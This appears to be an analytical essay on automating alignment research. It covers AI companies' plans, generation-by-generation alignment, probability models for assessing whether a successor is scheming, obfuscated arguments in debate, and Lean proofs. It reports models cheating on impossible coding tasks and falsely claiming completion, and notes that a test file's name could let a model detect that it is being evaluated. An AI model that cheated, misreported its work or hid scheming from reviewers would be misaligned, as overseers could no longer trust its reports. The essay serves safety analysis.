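| Agents on scored problems | Find methods that improve a measure | People |
| The first stage of Carlsmith's plan | Research that experiments or proofs can check | Mostly people |
| Minimum viable product | All alignment research, at the level of top experts | People and AI |
| Replacing human researchers | All alignment research, without people | AI |

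### What AI companies plan now

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly develop their own successors (*An Alien Mind*, 2026). He writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but gives priority to self-improvement and automated alignment research because they are more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz concludes, in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, that Pachocki is ultimately counting on automated alignment researchers.

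Anthropic gives a similar reason for its experiments with automated researchers. Chen and colleagues write that as AI begins to build itself, automation becomes more important for letting safety research keep pace. One critic, CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from the company's behaviour that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead over competitors to do alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

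In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, described what he sees as the companies' shared approach. They train a model to have a good character, have models help supervise their own training as they get stronger, and watch closely for bad behaviour. Irving thinks this could work but knows of no strong argument that it will be enough for superintelligence.

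Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, is also doubtful. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI systems to find the solution while they are rapidly improving themselves. If the solution needs a new concept, those systems would have to be very original to find it.

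### One generation at a time

Few of these plans expect people to align a superintelligence in one step. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a May 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a version in which each generation of AI helps to align the next:

1. Developers confirm that the first agent is not scheming.
2. Copies of that agent work with human researchers on methods for aligning a slightly more capable successor.
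3. Together they estimate the probability that the successor is scheming. The paper calls this an overall safety assessment.
4. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the successor, which joins the work on the generation after it.

Proponents hope that each generation of AI will differ so little from the next that it can solve the next one's alignment problems. This resembles a proof by induction, which establishes a first case and then shows that each case leads to the next, except that the steps here are uncertain. If each assessment of a successor's safety has an independent 95% chance of being right, ten in a row will all be right only about 60% of the time. At 99% each, the figure rises to about 90%. When the successor will also do alignment research, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge that research.

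The agents' work also becomes more conceptual over time. Early on, they improve scores, build test environments and monitor other models, while people choose the targets and decide what the results mean. Later, the agents propose new lines of research and new ways to measure success. The paper's examples of such ideas, the weak-to-strong experiment and its score, both came from people. The fourth premise is therefore true only of the plan's later stages.

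### If models do well only on scored problems

If models remain far better at problems whose solutions can be scored than at anything else, people would have to supply the concepts and the scoring measures, and agents would do most of the remaining work.

Cotton-Barratt points out that running alignment experiments takes largely the same abilities as running experiments to make AI more capable. Automation would therefore speed up both, though probably not equally, because developers can usually measure a model's capabilities directly, adjust the training and try again. Alignment researchers have to rely on indirect measures, so their work involves more judgement.

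If automation makes a share $s$ of a field's work $k$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole field speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

Suppose agents do scored work ten times as fast as people, and that such work makes up 90% of capabilities research but only 50% of alignment research. Capabilities research would then proceed 5.3 times as fast, and alignment research 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could only double the speed of alignment research, because people would still have to do the other half.

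AI companies already report large increases in output. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Neither figure shows how much faster research has become, since much of the extra work may be of little value. The figures also don't separate alignment work from capabilities work.

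Chen and colleagues argue that work on scored problems is comparatively safe to automate because researchers can use a benchmark to tell whether a method works, instead of relying on flawed human judgement. They are right about measuring whether the score improved, but people still have to choose what to score.

In this case Cotton-Barratt sees little reason to hurry the automation of experiments, because progress in capabilities will bring it anyway. Working out what the agents should measure would be more useful. Africa similarly recommends that funders stop paying for the capacity to carry out research and invest heavily in researchers with good taste.

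Such researchers are hard to find, however. Resolution, the alignment nonprofit that launched as Sequent, says that experienced researchers are scarce and that this kind of judgement comes from long experience and intensive mentoring. Yet it does not currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. If other organisations do the same while agents take over the routine work that beginners learn from, the field could run short of the people it most needs. Training new researchers would therefore be worth funding even if agents could do a beginner's tasks more cheaply.

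### If people cannot judge what models invent

Models might instead start to produce new alignment concepts. The second premise would then be false, since the models would no longer be limited to recombination, but the plans could still fail if researchers had no reliable way to tell which concepts were right.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth earlier made a similar point by comparing automated research to outsourcing. A buyer who knows little about a field may ask for the wrong thing and cannot easily tell an excellent contractor from one who only sounds convincing. Spending more does not solve this, because the buyer doesn't know whom to pay. If Wentworth is right, people can safely delegate alignment research only as far as they understand it.

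People often rely on expertise they lack, because they can judge it by its results. A patient who knows no medicine can see whether a treatment worked and can ask how a surgeon's earlier patients fared. But people will have to decide whether to trust the research behind a superintelligence before they can see whether the superintelligence behaves well, and new AI systems have no track record with superintelligence.

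Carlsmith also suggests judging work by how it was produced. Someone who can't follow string theory may still trust a textbook on it because they know competent physicists wrote it. This evidence is weaker for AI, because a model may have learned to write whatever its reviewers like, while a researcher usually has good reason to think a colleague is trying to get the right answer.

Carlsmith also notes that anyone who thinks people could solve alignment without AI already assumes that those people would recognise a solution. This is a fair reply to Wentworth, provided the AI's work is at a human level and resembles what a human researcher might write. The reply is much less reassuring about work that relies on unfamiliar concepts.

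### Why the errors could be hard to find

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives several reasons why AI research could mislead people even when no model intends to. One is that human judgement has blind spots. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted without direct evidence that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Agents trained on human judgements of research will also learn the mistakes in those judgements.

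Training that rewards reviewers' approval also tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose an agent's early work contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 90. Training will tend to remove those 90 and leave the other 10. The work has improved, but reviewers now find nothing wrong with it and may conclude that it is flawless.

Some of the remaining errors may be unlike any that people make. An agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which would let the model being tested detect the test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Models can also detect much subtler clues. Agents may produce so much research that people have to rush their reviews, and some of the agents' arguments may use concepts that no reviewer understands.

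The paper cites evidence that current models misreport their work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Researchers caught these cases, so they are only indirect evidence that reviewers would miss misleading claims. The paper convincingly explains why reviewers might miss more errors in research by AIs than in research by humans, but it does not measure the difference.

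Researchers in other sciences also miss errors, but later experiments expose many of them. Alignment researchers may not find theirs in time, because developers could deploy a dangerous system before anyone realizes its safety assessment was too optimistic.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

A safety assessment can also be badly wrong even when each study behind it is sound. Suppose researchers initially think there is a 20% chance that the next model is scheming. An agent then writes ten papers, each describing a different test. A model that isn't scheming passes every test, while a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each one. The model passes all ten.

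If the tests are independent, a scheming model had a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing this, so the probability that the model is scheming falls from 20% to about 0.024%.

Now suppose that all ten tests depend on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model passes every test. With $p$ for the initial probability of scheming, $q$ for the probability that the theory is wrong and $n$ for the number of tests, the probability that a model which passed them all is scheming is

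$$\frac{p\left[(1-q)\,2^{-n}+q\right]}{p\left[(1-q)\,2^{-n}+q\right]+(1-p)}$$

| Tests passed | Probability of scheming if the tests are independent | Probability if they share the doubtful theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.024% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

After ten papers, the true risk is about 100 times the apparent risk, and ten more papers hardly reduce it. Testing the theory would help far more. If a separate experiment lowered the chance that the theory is wrong from 10% to 1%, the risk after ten papers would fall to about 0.27%.

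In real research nobody knows these numbers, and the shared assumption may have gone unnoticed. Copies of one model have the same parameters and training data, so they are likely to overlook the same things. Human reviewers share biases too. New abilities can also undermine many studies at once. If the next model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it could not becomes unreliable. Developers could make the evidence simpler to combine by asking an agent to pick out a few decisive papers, but they would then have to trust the agent's choice.

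### Starting with research that people can check

To address these problems, Carlsmith proposes that developers first automate the alignment research that experiments or formal methods can check. They would then use this automated labour to improve the methods for judging the rest, and automate conceptual research last.

Automated researchers could, for example, run many experiments on how people and AI systems can best judge arguments together. They could study models' internal activity to find out whether a model is reasoning honestly, and test how behaviour learned on easy tasks carries over to harder ones. They might also propose methods that people had not thought of but could test. Even a model that might be scheming could do some of this work if people could check the results thoroughly enough, though Carlsmith considers using such a model dangerous and would want it to be temporary.

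One of his possibilities is especially relevant to imitators. Developers might train a model on the work of an excellent alignment researcher, whom he calls Bob, until its output was reliably as good as Bob's, even on questions whose answers nobody could check. If this worked, imitation would be an advantage, because people would have reason to trust the model as they trust Bob. The model could be useful without surpassing Bob, since developers could run many copies of it at high speed. But it would need to be as original as Bob, and few researchers in such a young field have written enough to train on. If Byrnes is right about continual learning, the model would also not keep learning as Bob would.

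The order matters because the plan could be circular. If people need a lot of new conceptual research to build the first trustworthy AI researcher, they can't get it from that researcher. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they don't need it, and that more experimental work of the kind done now will be enough. If he is right, the fourth premise is false for the first stage of his plan, and the weakness of the evidence that today's models are conceptually original is no reason to abandon the plan.

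The harder step is moving from work that developers can check to work that they can't. Developers might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it also learns to design good ones. To find out whether it had, they would need to recognise a good honesty test, which is the ability they lack.

Researchers can study this step on questions whose answers they know. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests giving non-experts AI help with judgements that experts can check, or having agents work on research problems that people solved after the models' training data ended. A separate team could also hide errors in a collection of papers and count how many the reviewers find. Success would be encouraging, but researchers would still have to argue that the method also works where no expert knows the answer.

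### Debate and the flaws that nobody can locate

The experiments would also test methods of scalable oversight, which use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. Most of these methods break a difficult question into easier ones. In debate, for example, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. A false argument must contain a false step, so the honest side should be able to win by pointing to it.

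This fails if the honest side cannot find the flawed step. Irving told 80,000 Hours about experiments in which Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answer. Barnes fixed several weaknesses in the rules but could not stop a dishonest debater from winning with a complicated argument that was wrong in a place neither debater could identify. The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong, and the other could demand to know what.

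Suppose such an argument has 200 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to examine only one. A debater who knows which step is false can win, but one who has to guess has a 1 in 200 chance. Researchers call these "obfuscated arguments", and Irving says nobody has a good solution to them.

Experiments on current models may miss such problems. Irving says models can argue this way for only a couple of rounds before their accuracy declines, whereas people can debate for hours. Tests on short debates therefore provide little evidence about how a superintelligence would argue.

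Safety assessments raise a further difficulty, because debate works best when a conclusion follows strictly from a chain of steps. In an assessment, some steps are matters of judgement, such as how far results from model organisms apply to the next model, and many of these judgements depend on each other, as the ten papers do. Breaking up the question still helps if people judge the parts better than they judge the whole, but no current method reliably combines the judgements about the parts into an answer to the whole question.

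### Formal mathematics as a filter

A computer-checked proof avoids some of these problems because nobody needs to trust its author. Resolution, which Irving co-founded, hopes to use such proofs in alignment research. It wants agents to alternate between theory and experiment so that each can expose false progress in the other.

Its first large result concerns a theorem about geometry. The solutions to polynomial equations can form shapes with corners or crossings, called singular points. To resolve the singularities, as *An ML approach to resolution of singularities* (2023) explains, mathematicians replace those points with smooth ones and leave the rest of the shape unchanged. The curve $y^2=x^3$, for example, has a sharp point at the origin. Substituting $y=tx$ gives $t^2x^2=x^3$, and dividing by $x^2$ leaves

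$$x=t^2$$

which is a smooth parabola. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a resolution always exists in what mathematicians call characteristic zero, which includes equations over the ordinary numbers. He won the Fields Medal for this work, as Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, recounts.

Neural networks have singular points too. For example, a tiny model might multiply its input by $a$ and then by $b$, when the correct output is always zero. It is right whenever $a=0$ or $b=0$, so its best settings form two lines that cross at a singular point. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* describes a theory that uses this kind of geometry to explain why networks generalise to cases they have not seen. Alignment researchers want to understand generalisation because they need models that behave well in training to keep behaving well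 in use.

Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 478* how Resolution translated the theorem into Lean. One researcher worked with agents on a short plan that people could read and a 112-page plan that closely followed the existing literature. A coordinating agent then assigned the steps to other agents, some working in ordinary mathematical notation and others in Lean. The project took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced about 600,000 lines. Resolution says it has already used the result to extend parts of the theory.

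This was scored work on a known theorem, so it is not evidence that models can supply new concepts, though it does make rigorous theory much less work for people who have them. But a proof can only establish what its definitions express, and Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. For example, a theorem might show that a training method makes unsafe behaviour rare. The theorem's value would depend on whether its definition of "unsafe" covered what people fear, and whether its assumptions held for real networks.

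Resolution expects its proofs to concern simplified models of AI, and says that experiments could always add to the confidence those proofs provide. People can also obtain a proof before they understand it. In *Resolutions*, Bhatt and Kollár (2026) announced that an anonymous sender had given them 4.5 million lines of Lean proving the resolution theorem in positive and mixed characteristic. They said they had only glanced at the AI-written explanations.

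If recognising good ideas is the obstacle, generating more ideas would achieve little. Money would be better spent on testing oversight methods on questions with known answers, finding and checking assumptions that many studies share, and theoretical work that makes vague claims precise enough to prove. Cotton-Barratt also recommends better training data and benchmarks for conceptual research. Using models from different developers would only partly reduce shared errors, because their answers are often similar.

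### If models can both invent and judge reliably

In the most hopeful case, models produce the concepts that alignment needs and can reliably identify which are sound. Cotton-Barratt thinks people would then be "approximately done", because such models could design the right experiments, improve the training of particular systems and estimate how confident to be in the results. Until then, the main purpose of automating other kinds of alignment work is to keep AI systems safe enough to avoid a catastrophe.

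Developers could easily believe they had reached this point when they had not. In both this case and the previous one, models offer new ideas that people find convincing, but the cases differ in whether the ideas are right. A record of success on questions with known answers would help distinguish the two, especially if the models had admitted when they were unsure. The models would also have to use their abilities honestly.

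Carlsmith warns that developers could have excellent automated researchers and still fail because they gave them too little computing power or time. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, notes that OpenAI has predicted it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months. His own estimate ranges from several months to several years. Once AI research is fully automated, automated researchers could build better ones, and alignment research would have to keep up.

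If Anthropic had a one-month lead, researchers who thought fifty times as fast as people could use it to do about four years of thinking. Experiments that train large models would not speed up nearly as much. Developers might therefore do the most good by slowing capabilities work and giving most of their computing power to alignment. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic wants AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their successors. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.
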